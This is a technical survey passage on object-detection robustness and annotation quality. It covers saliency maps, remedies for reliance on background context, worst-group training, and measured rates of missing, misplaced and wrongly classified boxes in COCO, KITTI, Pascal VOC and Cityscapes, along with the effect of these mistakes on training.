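Some remedies require engineers to know first which cue a detector relies on. A saliency map can help by marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Each detected box requires its own map, because an image may contain several objects. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) covers random parts of the image many times and records how much a given detection changes. This method uses only the detector's output, so it works with any detector architecture. *ODSmoothGrad* (2023) instead uses gradients to estimate how strongly each pixel affects the box's class score and position.

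A single saliency map shows little about what a detector generally relies on, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* averages the maps of many objects of the same class. If the average map for skis is bright where the skier stands, the detector probably relies on people to detect skis. Engineers do not have to suspect a particular cue in advance, and making the maps does not change the detector or reduce its accuracy.

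Maps can mislead, however. Plumb and colleagues show one that would lead a viewer to conclude that the classifier had ignored the person holding a racket. But when they removed the person, the classifier no longer found the racket, and when they removed only the racket, it still reported one. Maps also show where a cue is but not what it is, so a bright patch on a white truck could mean that the detector uses the truck's colour or its shape. *ODSmoothGrad* produces maps only for detected objects, so it has none for objects for which the detector never produced a candidate.

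Engineers can also look for cues in statistics. In 2020 Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Don’t Judge an Object by Its Context*, measured how much a classifier's belief in a class $b$ depends on another class $z$:

$$\text{bias}(b,z)=\frac{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ and } z}{\text{average probability of } b \text{ in images with } b \text{ but not } z}$$

If a classifier gives skis an average probability of 0.8 next to people and 0.2 elsewhere, the bias is 4. The calculation needs only a list of the classes in each image, so it can be run on thousands of class pairs, but it cannot detect unlabelled cues, such as snow. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a method that does not need such labels. On Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that mostly pairs water birds with water and land birds with land, the method picked out "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" as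 frequent elements. Engineers would still have to decide which of these are misleading. The most direct check is to cover a suspected cue and run the model again, as Plumb and colleagues did.

### Training on swapped backgrounds

The simplest remedy is to break the link between objects and their backgrounds in the training data. As with rare objects, engineers cut objects out and paste them into other images, after filling any holes where objects were removed from those images. They add these pictures to the original training set. A bear now appears on snow, grass and sand, so the background is a weaker clue to which animal it is.

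Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26-M on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 edited ones, using one kind of edit at a time. They tried swapping backgrounds and shrinking, enlarging, rotating and moving objects. On 990 unedited test photographs, AP rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points from a baseline of 87.7, and misses fell by 8.9 to 21.1 percent. The two improvements are the same result, because AP, expressed as a fraction, and the number of misses per image add up to exactly 1 in every version.

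The new versions of the detector also drew 22 to 36 percent more boxes, and the paper does not report how many of them were false alarms. Even if the original version averaged only one box per photograph, the new ones drew at least 0.2 more per photograph but found fewer than 0.03 additional objects. Most of the extra boxes must therefore be something else, such as false alarms, duplicates or objects that the annotators missed.

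It is also unclear whether the gain came from weakening the link with context. Shrinking objects in their own photographs helped more than swapping backgrounds, with gains of 2.6 and 2.2 points. On test images with swapped backgrounds, the version trained on such images kept 38.5 percent of its normal AP, compared with 34.6 percent for the baseline. Nearly all of the loss remained. (These figures are far below the 93 percent that the published YOLO26-M kept in the main experiment, so the two tests must differ considerably.)

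Editing images can also create new cues. If every pasted patch contains an object, a detector can learn to look for the edges of the patch. Plumb and colleagues faced this problem when they covered people with grey boxes to produce photographs of rackets without people, because a grey box would then always have indicated a racket. They therefore added an equal number of photographs in which a grey box covered the racket and left the person visible.

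Background swapping requires engineers to know where each object is, preferably its exact outline, but not which backgrounds are misleading. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) reduced the work of locating objects for classifiers. They roughly marked the birds in 287 Waterbirds images and trained a small network to find them in the rest. The original training images contained no water birds on land or land birds on water. A classifier trained on the images with swapped backgrounds still got 92 percent right in its worst combination of bird and background, compared with 33 percent for ordinary training on the original images.

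If backgrounds help to identify objects when the detector is in use, swapping them throws away useful information. In the YOLO26-M experiment, accuracy on normal photographs did not suffer, perhaps because only about 9 percent of the images were edited.

### Separating object and context

Janouskova and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses when the background is removed. They used a detector to find the main object, cropped the image to its box and gave the crop to SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP. Accuracy fell by 5.0 points on ImageNet and by 17.1 on Hard ImageNet, a subset of classes strongly associated with their surroundings. Some of this loss occurred because the detector had boxed the wrong object.

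To restore the context, they also ran the model on the whole image, weighted each answer's confidence by how clearly the box contained an object, and kept the answer with the higher result. This raised accuracy on ImageNet to 82.4 percent, compared with 82.1 percent for whole images alone. On animals with unusual backgrounds it reached 84.3 percent, compared with 82.4 for whole images and 83.0 for crops. The combination can still give the background too much influence. On Spawrious, a set of artificial dog pictures, another classifier scored 37.9 percent with whole images, 94.3 with crops and 83.0 with both.

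Singh and colleagues separate an object's appearance from its context inside a classifier. They divide the features that feed its last layer into two halves. When a training image shows skis without a person, they replace the second half with an average of its recent values and do not update its weights, so the network can improve only through the first half. They train both halves on all other images. The first half must therefore learn what skis look like on their own, while the second can still learn that skis usually appear with people. At test time the classifier uses both halves.

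They compared this with simpler methods on the 20 COCO classes that depended most on another class. The scores are AP for classifying whole images. Scores are not comparable across columns, because AP tends to be lower when a test set contains few images of the class.

| Training method | Usual companion absent | Usual companion present |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 66.2 |
| Without images that show both | 28.4 | 28.7 |
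| Tenfold weight for images without the companion | 30.4 | 60.8 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 66.0 |

The tenfold weight helped most when the companion was absent but lowered performance by 5.4 points when it was present. Splitting the features gained 4.3 points when the companion was absent, with almost no loss when it was present. Splitting requires a list of the problematic pairs, which can be found using the bias ratio, and at least some images that show one object without the other. There may be very few such images. The training data had 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 of skis alone.

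Singh and colleagues left detection for future work. Such methods may help less there, because both methods improve the choice of class for an object that the model has already been given. In *ContextShift*, the main problem was that no candidate box appeared near the object, so a better classifier would have had nothing to label. The crops of Janouskova and colleagues also depend on a detector, which may miss objects in unusual places.

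### Minimising the worst group's loss

Another approach keeps the images as they are and changes what training minimises. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training images into groups, one for each combination of class and cue. For bears and dogs with or without snow, that makes four. In place of the average loss over all images, training minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

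$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$ and $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$. Suppose 95 images show bears on snow and 5 show bears on grass. Model A has an average loss of 0.05 on snow and 3.0 on grass, while model B has 0.3 on snow and 0.4 on grass. Averaged over all 100 images, the loss is 0.20 for A and 0.31 for B, so ordinary training selects A. The new rule compares the models on their worst group, where the loss is 3.0 for A and 0.4 for B, so it selects B.

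The formula alone is not enough, because a large network can memorise the five bears on grass. The loss of every group is then close to zero, so minimising the largest one no longer helps. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also limited how closely the network could fit its training data, either by stopping training early or by penalising large parameters. They tested this on Waterbirds, where only 56 of the 4,795 training images show water birds on land.

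| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until the network fits every image | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Worst-group, until the network fits every image | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Ordinary, large parameters penalised | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Worst-group, large parameters penalised | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Worst-group, stopped early | 93.2 | 86.0 |

Adding the penalty to ordinary training made accuracy much worse for the smallest group, because a network that could no longer memorise the exceptions relied on the background. Using the penalty with the new loss raised accuracy in the worst group by almost 25 points over ordinary full training and lowered average accuracy by less than one point. The average reflects the training mix, in which the background is usually a good clue, so the method lost little useful context on this dataset.

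Worst-group training requires more advance knowledge than the other remedies. Engineers must know the cue and record it for every training image. Each group also needs examples because, as with reweighting, a group without images contributes nothing to the formula. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the water birds on land and the land birds on water from the training set, accuracy in the worst group fell from 82.2 to 27.6 percent. Applying the method to a detector would also mean grouping objects instead of images, since one photograph can show a car on a road and a dog on a sofa.

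If the groups are unknown, training can minimise the average loss of the images with the highest loss, such as the top 5 percent. *Just Train Twice* (2021) explains that this average is an upper bound on the loss of the worst group if the chosen share is close to the size of the smallest group. The images with the highest loss may be bears on grass or dogs mislabelled as bears. Wrong labels can also cause problems when the groups are known. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, warns that the model may severely overfit wrong labels if one group contains many of them. If 10 of the 56 water birds on land were really land birds, the network would have to learn those 10 mistakes to bring the group's loss down.

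## Kinds of annotation mistakes and how common they are

The number of missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes in a dataset depends on how people annotate it and on what counts as a mistake.

### How people make annotations

In the simplest procedure, an annotator with a list of classes and written instructions searches an image, draws a rectangle around each object and picks its class. A second person may then check the result. Missing boxes are the hardest mistakes for this reviewer to catch, because finding an overlooked object means searching the whole image again, while a glance is often enough to judge whether a box fits.

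To save time, many companies have an existing detector draw the first boxes, called pre-labels, which annotators then correct. Annotators mostly approve or reject these boxes instead of searching for objects, so they may overlook an object that the detector missed because no box draws attention to it.

### What suppliers say goes wrong

For *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), Saeeda, Johansson and colleagues interviewed 20 experts on automated driving from six companies and four research institutes in Europe. They sorted the problems the experts described into 18 types under three headings: completeness (something required is absent), accuracy (a label is wrong) and consistency (people label the same thing differently). Besides mistakes themselves, the list includes causes of mistakes, such as ambiguous instructions, and gaps in coverage,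 such as too few images of rain.

Many of the complaints concerned instructions. One expert said annotators should not have to read 140 pages to understand them. Another recalled a project that asked for "relevant" pedestrians without defining the word, so annotators disagreed about cases such as a person on a scooter. A class list from the United States had no entry for trams. Requirements also get lost between the car manufacturer, its suppliers and the annotators, who often do not know what the data is for, although this can affect how they should draw a box. One engineer warned against making boxes too small, because a car that underestimates an object's size may hit it.

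Checking is limited because reviewing everything by hand costs too much. Saeeda and colleagues showed their list to four industry experts, who considered systematic mistakes among the most damaging because a model learns them as if they were correct. One interviewee gave the example of annotators consistently mislabeling a subset such as red cars. The interviews are good evidence of what experienced people believe goes wrong, but they do not measure how often it happens.

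Several interviewees blamed fatigue for mistakes. In *Smooth bounding box for object detection*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) base a training method on the assumption that fatigue causes box errors, but they don't measure it. For text, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people as they labelled sentiment. Over the project, the average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. The trend was clear for two of the three people. The labellers may have stopped thinking about each text, but runs also get longer if later texts happen to be more alike. Drawing boxes may also tire people differently from labelling text.

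### A new set of annotations for four benchmarks

The best counts of mistakes come from annotating the same images again with more care. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (September 2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues re-annotated COCO's 5,000 validation images, Pascal VOC and two driving datasets, Cityscapes and KITTI. They paid for 5,000 hours of work, split into small tasks.

First, annotators looked through each image for one class at a time and put a point on every object that might belong to it. Three people did this in turn, each adding points for objects the earlier ones had missed. Next, an annotator drew a tight box around each marked object, and another checked it. Then at least 11 people voted on the class of each box, with "can't solve" as an option. Some boxes, especially ambiguous ones, received up to 44 votes. Experts also looked for missed objects and removed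 duplicates.

Such a thorough search takes a long time. On COCO, annotators took an average of 2.5 seconds to check one image for one class. Checking 5,000 images three times for each of 80 classes therefore takes about 830 hours. The same search of COCO's 118,000 training images would take nearly 20,000 hours, four times the project's whole budget, so those images kept their original annotations. For the Cityscapes training images, annotators kept the original boxes and only added missing ones.

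### Accepting a suggested label

During the vote, annotators saw a suggested class, which was the one someone had been looking for when they placed the point. To test whether seeing the suggestion influenced the votes, Penquitt and colleagues had other people label samples of about 1,000 objects without it. The table shows the average share of votes for the suggested class.

| Objects | Without suggestion (%) | With suggestion (%) |
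|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen items | 73.4 | 90.2 |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Cityscapes | 82.7 | 88.8 |
| COCO, people | 88.3 | 87.6 |
| KITTI | 88.6 | 86.8 |

The suggestion had a large effect on kitchen items, where a cup can look like a bowl, but not on people. Because voting without suggestions took about twice as long, the researchers kept them and corrected the votes statistically. This lowered the kitchen figure to 80.6 percent, still above the 73.4 percent measured without suggestions.

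These suggestions came from people, but annotators also accept wrong suggestions from machines. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels proposed by an AI system. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they corrected more of its errors. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) tested visual cues showing how uncertain a model is about each box's position. People who saw the cues edited low-uncertainty boxes less often than those who didn't. This saves effort if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable, but if they aren't, annotators are most likely to miss errors in the boxes marked as low-uncertainty.

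Reviewers may also miss annotation mistakes. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) warns that reviewers, like annotators, tend to see what they expect. It also notes that annotators are more likely to choose a label they have used recently.

### Missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong classes

Penquitt and colleagues counted mistakes by comparing the new boxes with the original ones. If a new box had an IoU of at most 0.1 with every original box, they counted a missing box. If its highest IoU was between 0.1 and 0.5, they counted a misplaced box. If a new box and an original box had an IoU above 0.7 but different classes, they counted a wrong class.

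They applied two criteria. The loose one includes every object whose class received at least half the votes. The strict one includes only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class received at least 80 percent of the votes. The table gives the mistakes as percentages of the number of original annotations.

| Dataset | Missing, loose | Misplaced, loose | Wrong class, loose | Missing, strict | Misplaced, strict | Wrong class, strict |
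|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4 | 18.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| COCO | 44.1 | 21.0 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 9.5 | 0.3 |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6 | 7.0 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Cityscapes | 8.4 | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

Under the loose criterion, missing boxes are the most common mistake in all four datasets, and Penquitt and colleagues call them the main source of error. But under the strict criterion, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in every dataset except Cityscapes. Cityscapes is probably an exception because annotators kept the original boxes in its training images. Only 1,130 misplaced boxes came to light in those 2,975 images, compared with 1,255 in the 500 validation images, which they annotated from scratch.

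The boundary between missing and misplaced boxes is also somewhat arbitrary. If the original annotator overlooked a person standing behind someone else, the new box for that person may overlap the neighbour's box with an IoU of 0.2, and the omission is then counted as a misplaced box. The rule is more lenient with large objects. A 10-pixel shift makes a box of 20 by 20 pixels count as misplaced, but not one of 100 by 100.

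Wrong classes are rare, though probably more common than the table suggests, because it includes only boxes that match closely. An expert checked 200 random original labels from each dataset and found six that were certainly wrong in COCO, five in KITTI, three in Cityscapes and one in Pascal VOC, or between 0.5 and 3 percent.

The new annotations also contain mistakes. On COCO, 3,057 original boxes had no counterpart among the new ones, and reviewers who checked them manually judged that two thirds marked valid objects. Experts also searched 600 COCO images for missing objects and estimated that the original annotations missed 13.1 percent of all objects and the new ones 6.1 percent. Restoring valid original boxes lowered the estimate for the new annotations to 3.6 percent.

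### Why COCO's figure falls from 44 to 7 percent

The two criteria differ in both object size and agreement among voters. The numbers of missing boxes on COCO show how much each matters.

| Minimum share of votes | Any height | At least 25 pixels | At least 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16,219 | 7,224 | 3,182 |
| 80% | 11,855 | 5,949 | 2,685 |

Most of the objects missing from COCO are small, and annotators usually agreed on what they were once someone had pointed them out. Applied separately, a minimum height of 40 pixels removes four fifths of the missing boxes, and a stricter requirement for agreement between annotators removes about a quarter.

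Both percentages divide the number of missing objects by all 36,781 original boxes, large and small, so neither is the share of objects that the original annotators missed. The 7.3 percent counts only tall missing objects, and would be higher if divided by the number of tall original boxes. The 44.1 percent overstates the share missed, because the 16,219 missing objects are only 32 percent of the 51,487 objects in the new annotations. That is still far above the experts' estimate of 13.1 percent. The experts counted 7.8 objects per image, compared with 10.3 in the new annotations, so they may have been less exhaustive in crowded scenes, or their sample may have contained fewer such scenes.

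### Objects left out on purpose

Some of the omissions follow the datasets' own rules. COCO lets annotators draw a single "crowd" box around a dense group, such as books on a full shelf, because boxing each object takes a long time. When Penquitt and colleagues boxed every visible object individually, the number of labelled books rose from 1,161 to 3,218, apples from 239 to 1,186 and carrots from 371 to 2,039. They attribute a substantial part of COCO's missing boxes to crowd annotations but do not give a figure.

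KITTI's annotators marked some areas as "don't care" regions and left the objects in them unlabelled. Excluding these regions lowers the number of missing boxes under the loose criterion from 22,710 to 6,650, or from 57 to 17 percent of the original annotations. Under the strict criterion, the share falls from 2.4 to 1.0 percent. An annotator who skipped a distant car in such a region made no mistake, but the dataset is still incomplete for anyone who needs such cars labelled.

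*From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians, gives between 42 and 683 overlooked pedestrians for the same comparison, against 896 in the original annotations. The count depends on the minimum height, the required agreement and the treatment of "don't care" regions, so a percentage of missing boxes means little without these three conditions.

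### Mistakes and disagreements

Two annotators can also draw different boxes when neither has made a mistake. *Label Convergence* (Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst, 2024) shows a photograph that two people annotated for LVIS, the dataset with about 1,200 classes. They disagreed on whether a pair of cupboard doors was one cupboard or two, and on whether to include the drawer in the cupboard. The annotations also contain real mistakes. One annotator overlooked a cupboard, and somebody labelled a window as a cupboard.

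Better instructions could settle the question of the drawer and specify whether the box around a half-hidden car should cover only the visible part or the car's estimated full length. But if only a strip of the roof is visible, the annotator can't tell whether the vehicle is a car or a van, or exactly where its hidden end is, however good the instructions are.

Experts can appear to miss thousands of objects even when they follow their instructions. *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (Prokhorov and Kalinin, 2026) compares two sets of expert annotations of the same acne photographs. The first set has 13 boxes per image and the second has 27, because the second group had instructions to mark more of the spots. If the second set is taken as correct, the first is missing about half the boxes.

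### Soft labels

A soft label records annotators' votes as probabilities, which preserves the doubt that an ordinary single-class label discards. If 8 of 11 people call a vehicle a van, 2 call it a car and 1 answers "can't solve", the soft label is 0.73 for van, 0.18 for car and 0.09 for "can't solve". For one box in Pascal VOC that could refer to either a dog or a sofa, 69 percent of the votes went to the sofa, 8 percent to the dog and most of the rest to "can't solve".

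On COCO, two or more classes tied for the most votes on only 0.6 percent of the boxes, but about 8 percent (4,580 of 56,067) had no class with more than half the votes.

Eleven votes give only a rough estimate. If 8 of 11 votes are for "van", the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all potential annotators who would say "van" runs from 43 to 90 percent. In the KITTI pedestrian study, Penquitt and colleagues found that the interval averaged 41 percentage points wide with 11 votes and 24 with about 48.

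The wording of the question also affects how many mistakes annotators make. The cheapest method in that study asked 11 people whether each box contained a pedestrian, and several hundred of its answers conflicted with the final labels. Asking separately whether the object was a real person and what that person was doing produced fewer conflicts. Correcting the original dataset with the cheapest method's answers introduced more errors than it removed.

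A soft label also doesn't show whether votes were split because the object was ambiguous or because voters were inattentive. Experts judged that 99 objects in a COCO sample clearly belonged to the suggested class, but for 7 of these, the class had received less than a quarter of the crowd's votes. These soft labels record doubt only about the class. To record doubt about a box's position, several people would have to draw each box independently.

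### How far annotators agree

Annotators for the *EPIC-KITCHENS VISOR Benchmark* (2022) also disagreed more about whether an object was there than about its edges. Five people outlined objects in the same 186 images of kitchens, working from a list of 1,422 possible objects, which should have made it harder to overlook anything. All five agreed that 295 were not visible. At least one person outlined each of the other 1,127, but 187 of those, or 17 percent, were not outlined by everyone. For the objects that all five outlined, the average IoU between any two people was 90 percent. A comparable figure for COCO's outlines is about 80 percent.

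A raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, because people who label nearly everything "car" will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. If two people disagree on 10 percent of objects and chance would produce 50 percent, alpha is 0.8. *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) gives 0.67 as the usual benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 for very good.

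To apply alpha to boxes, a program must first match boxes that refer to the same object, usually by requiring a minimum IoU. If one annotator has no matching box, the program can record that annotator's label as "no object". Prokhorov and Kalinin object that a fixed minimum discards information, since it treats two boxes that just miss it as no more similar than boxes at opposite ends of the image. Their measure gives partial credit for closeness. By this measure, annotators of historical documents came close to the best possible score, presumably because paragraphs have clear edges, while scores for the acne photographs varied widely.

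Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, simulated groups of 2 to 18 annotators with realistic errors. Agreement rose quickly as the first annotators were added, but improved little beyond six to eight. When the group was split evenly between two labelling conventions, agreement stayed lower even with more people, because extra votes average out random mistakes but don't resolve different readings of the same instruction.

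### The ceiling that disagreement implies

If two annotators cannot reproduce each other's boxes, a detector scored against one of them is unlikely to reach an AP of 100. To estimate a realistic maximum for LVIS, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst used 5,000 images that were annotated twice for a consistency check by Gupta and colleagues. They treated one set of boxes as the ground truth and the other as a detector's output, giving every box the same confidence. The average AP was 65.1, with a 95 percent interval from 62.6 to 67.5. Co-DETR, a leading detector at the time, scored 66.8 on the same images. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst concluded that annotation quality now limits results on LVIS more than detector design does.

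On two specialised datasets, detectors were still well below the estimated ceiling. For chest X-rays the ceiling was 44 to 50 and the best detector scored 31.4. For historical documents the figures were 80 to 84 and 49.8. These ceilings are less reliable, because many of the images had more than two annotators and the researchers converted alpha into AP with a straight line:

$$\text{AP}=0.836\,\alpha+0.197$$

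Perfect agreement, with an alpha of 1, would give an impossible AP of 1.03 on a scale that ends at 1.

Even the LVIS figure is not a true upper limit, because a detector can agree with annotators better than they agree with one another. Suppose three quarters of annotators would call a certain vehicle a van and one quarter would call it a car. Two random annotators agree with a probability of

$$0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$$

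A detector that always outputs "van" agrees with a randomly chosen annotator 75 percent of the time. Its boxes can likewise match the annotators' boxes more closely than those match each other. If one person draws a 100 by 100 pixel box 5 pixels too far left and another draws it 5 pixels too far right, their boxes have an IoU of 0.82, but a box halfway between has an IoU of 0.90 with each. A detector can also rank its boxes by confidence, which raises AP, whereas the annotators' boxes had no ranking. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst note that a detector could exceed the ceiling by learning the convention of a dominant group of annotators.

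The LVIS ceiling is close to the COCO record of 66.2, but it cannot explain why COCO scores have levelled off, because LVIS has its own classes and annotations. Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst also compared COCO's original annotations with a second set covering five classes, and got an AP of only 28. They did not treat this as a ceiling, mainly because the two groups of annotators followed different instructions.

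## What annotation mistakes do to training and to test scores

During training, every candidate that matches no annotated object counts as background. If an annotator overlooked a cyclist, the loss therefore falls when the network gives the candidates on that cyclist a low "cyclist" probability. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) calls this false-negative supervision. Because the detector is trained to give a high probability to annotated cyclists and a low one to similar-looking cyclists that were overlooked, its confidence ends up in between.

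### Missing boxes and confidence

Suppose the network cannot tell a group of objects apart, and annotators left a share $m$ of them without a box. If the network gives all of them the same probability $p$, the average cross-entropy is

$$L(p)=-(1-m)\log p-m\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

$$\frac{1-m}{p}=\frac{m}{1-p}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-m$$

With 40 percent of the boxes missing, the confidence settles at 0.6. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 then rejects every object in the group, including those that look exactly like the annotated ones. If 13 percent are missing, as experts estimated for COCO's validation images, the confidence is 0.87 and the objects pass the same threshold.

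The result assumes the omissions are random. In practice, annotators skip small and half-hidden objects more often, and the network can learn this pattern. Suppose half of the cars are near and half are distant, and boxes are missing for 5 percent of the near cars and 75 percent of the distant ones. The overall share of missing boxes is still 40 percent, but the detector gives near cars a confidence of 0.95 and distant ones 0.25. The formula also assumes that the network doesn't memorise which training objects had boxes, and that labelled and unlabelled objects carry equal weight in an ordinary cross-entropy loss. Focal loss with $\gamma=2$ would lower the confidence in the first example further, to about 0.54.

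Average precision (AP) can hide this effect because it depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If omissions lower the confidence of all cyclists to 0.6 but signposts still score 0.1, the order is unchanged. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.5 would recover the cyclists. But a team that chooses its threshold on validation images with the same omissions may raise it instead, because correct detections of unlabelled objects count as false alarms there.

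A common remedy for missing boxes is pseudo-labelling, in which a detector adds them during training. In one such method, Co-mining, two detectors train side by side and each learns from the other's confident detections. If the cut-off for "confident" is 0.7, a detector whose scores level off at 0.6 will never supply a pseudo-label. *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* points out that these methods also treat every object outside the list of classes as background, so the detector learns to ignore unfamiliar objects.

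### Misplaced boxes

Random errors in box position largely cancel out, but consistent ones do not. Suppose the true left edge of an object is at $x$, and annotators place it at $x+b+e_i$, where $b$ is a shared bias and $e_i$ a random error that averages zero. If the network cannot tell $n$ such objects apart and the loss is the squared distance, the best prediction is the mean of the annotated positions:

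$$\hat{x}=x+b+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i$$

Random errors of typically 8 pixels average out to about 0.8 pixels over 100 similar objects. A bias of 5 pixels stays at 5 pixels however many images the team adds, and it lowers IoU most for small objects. Detectors often use a loss based on IoU, for which this averaging holds only roughly.

Detectors learn the habits of the people who annotated their training data. COCO's annotators outlined objects with a polygon tool that could not cut holes, so the holes in scissor handles are filled in. *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors trained on these outlines often fill in the holes too. The detectors also tend to include the objects standing on a dining table in the table's outline, as many of the annotators did.

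Random errors stop cancelling out when they are large. In *FMG-Det*, Hannan, Doster and colleagues (2025) randomly shifted and resized the training boxes of Pascal VOC and tested on clean boxes. At a noise level of 0.2 the boxes move slightly, and at 0.8 they lie almost completely off the object. The table shows the AP of an ordinary Faster R-CNN and of the researchers' method, which repairs boxes before training.

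| Noise level | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 77.3 | 71.9 | 44.3 | 19.3 | 13.5 |
| FMG-Det | 75.7 | 73.2 | 69.3 | 62.6 | 50.2 |

The collapse beyond 0.2 probably has to do with how training matches candidate boxes to annotated ones. *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations* (2020) reports a similar experiment in which 40 percent noise left an average IoU of only 0.45 between the altered and original boxes. With boxes that far off, the training program labels many candidates on empty background as objects and many good candidates as background, so the errors are no longer scattered around the right answer.

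Human annotators make much smaller errors than the ones that caused the collapse, and their outlines typically agree at 80 to 90 percent IoU. The 5-point loss at a noise level of 0.2 is therefore a better guide to real datasets. Hannan and colleagues also note that random noise is harder for a model to learn than the consistent errors people make. But a detector that learns a consistent error will repeat it in use.

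They found box noise even more harmful when the detector had only a few training examples per class, as one would expect if the errors cancel out only over many examples.

Zhou and colleagues try to make training less sensitive to the annotators' shared error. They compare each predicted box with the annotated box, a version enlarged by a few pixels and a version shrunk by the same amount, and compute the loss from whichever of the three fits best. They report higher accuracy for several detectors. But the method tolerates errors in both directions, so it does not correct boxes that are consistently too large. A test set labelled by the same annotators could not reveal this problem, because its boxes would have the same bias.

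### Wrong classes and soft labels

Random class mistakes work like random omissions. If annotators label 10 percent of vans as cars, and nothing in the images distinguishes these vans from the rest, the detector gives vans a "van" probability of about 0.9. It still classifies them correctly as long as "van" remains the most common label for such objects. But if annotators make a systematic mistake, such as labelling every red car as a truck, colour becomes a reliable cue in the training data, and the detector will classify red cars as trucks with high confidence.

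Researchers disagree about which kind of mistake does more damage. Hannan and colleagues cite an earlier finding that box noise hurts much more than class noise. Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, cite the view that small box errors may be tolerable while missing or wrongly labelled objects seriously disrupt learning. The answer depends on how much of each mistake is present, and there is no natural way to equate a 20 percent shift of every box with wrong classes on 20 percent of them. *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations* tested mixtures with up to 60 percent wrong classes, whereas an expert's check of the four re-annotated benchmarks found wrong classes at rates between 0.5 and 3 percent. *Universal Noise Annotation* (2023) proposes a benchmark that combines several kinds of mistake, which is closer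 to real data than testing each kind alone.

Some objects have no single right class, and the same mathematics is a reason to use soft labels for them. With a soft label $q$, the loss $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$ is lowest at $p=q$. If 73 percent of voters call a type of vehicle a van, soft labels train the detector towards a confidence of 0.73, whereas a majority vote labels every such vehicle "van" and trains the detector towards a confidence of 1.

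Penquitt and colleagues tested this by training two detectors further on their re-annotated benchmarks, using the same boxes once with soft labels and once with the majority class. Soft labels helped only modestly. For RT-DETR on COCO, the average gap between confidence and the share of correct detections fell from 3.0 to 2.4 percentage points. YOLOv8-L had an AP of 50.2 on COCO either way, and its calibration improved on only two of the four datasets. They left out objects for which no class had a majority, where soft labels should matter most. They also suspect that loss functions designed for single-class labels weaken the effect.

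### Retraining on corrected annotations

Adding noise to labels shows how mistakes can affect a detector. To measure the effect of mistakes already in a dataset, researchers correct the labels and train again. Ma, Ushiku and Sagara did this in 2022, re-annotating parts of the COCO and Open Images datasets. Penquitt and colleagues have since done it with their new labels for three datasets. The table shows how many points AP changed when they trained on the new labels instead of the original ones.

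| Test labels | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR-L | YOLOv8-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, original | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Cityscapes, new | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Pascal VOC, original | −2.7 | +0.1 | −2.2 |
| Pascal VOC, new | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| KITTI, original | −36.3 | −44.0 | −43.4 |
| KITTI, new | +28.6 | +34.1 | +27.5 |

Detectors generally score best on labels made in the same way as their training labels. Correcting the KITTI training labels therefore appears to make detectors much worse when they are tested only on the original labels, and much better when they are tested only on the new ones. The researchers acknowledge that deciding which training labels are better requires a third set of labels that resembles neither.

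*Pseudo-Labeling Driven Refinement of Benchmark Object Detection Datasets* (2025) comes close to such a test. It used a model to correct COCO's training labels, then tested detectors on four sets of labels.

| Test labels | AP, trained on original COCO | AP, trained on corrected COCO |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 45.3 | 43.3 |
| COCO, re-annotated by the company Sama | 44.7 | 45.7 |
| Objects365 | 28.8 | 30.2 |
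| Pascal VOC | 62.4 | 62.9 |

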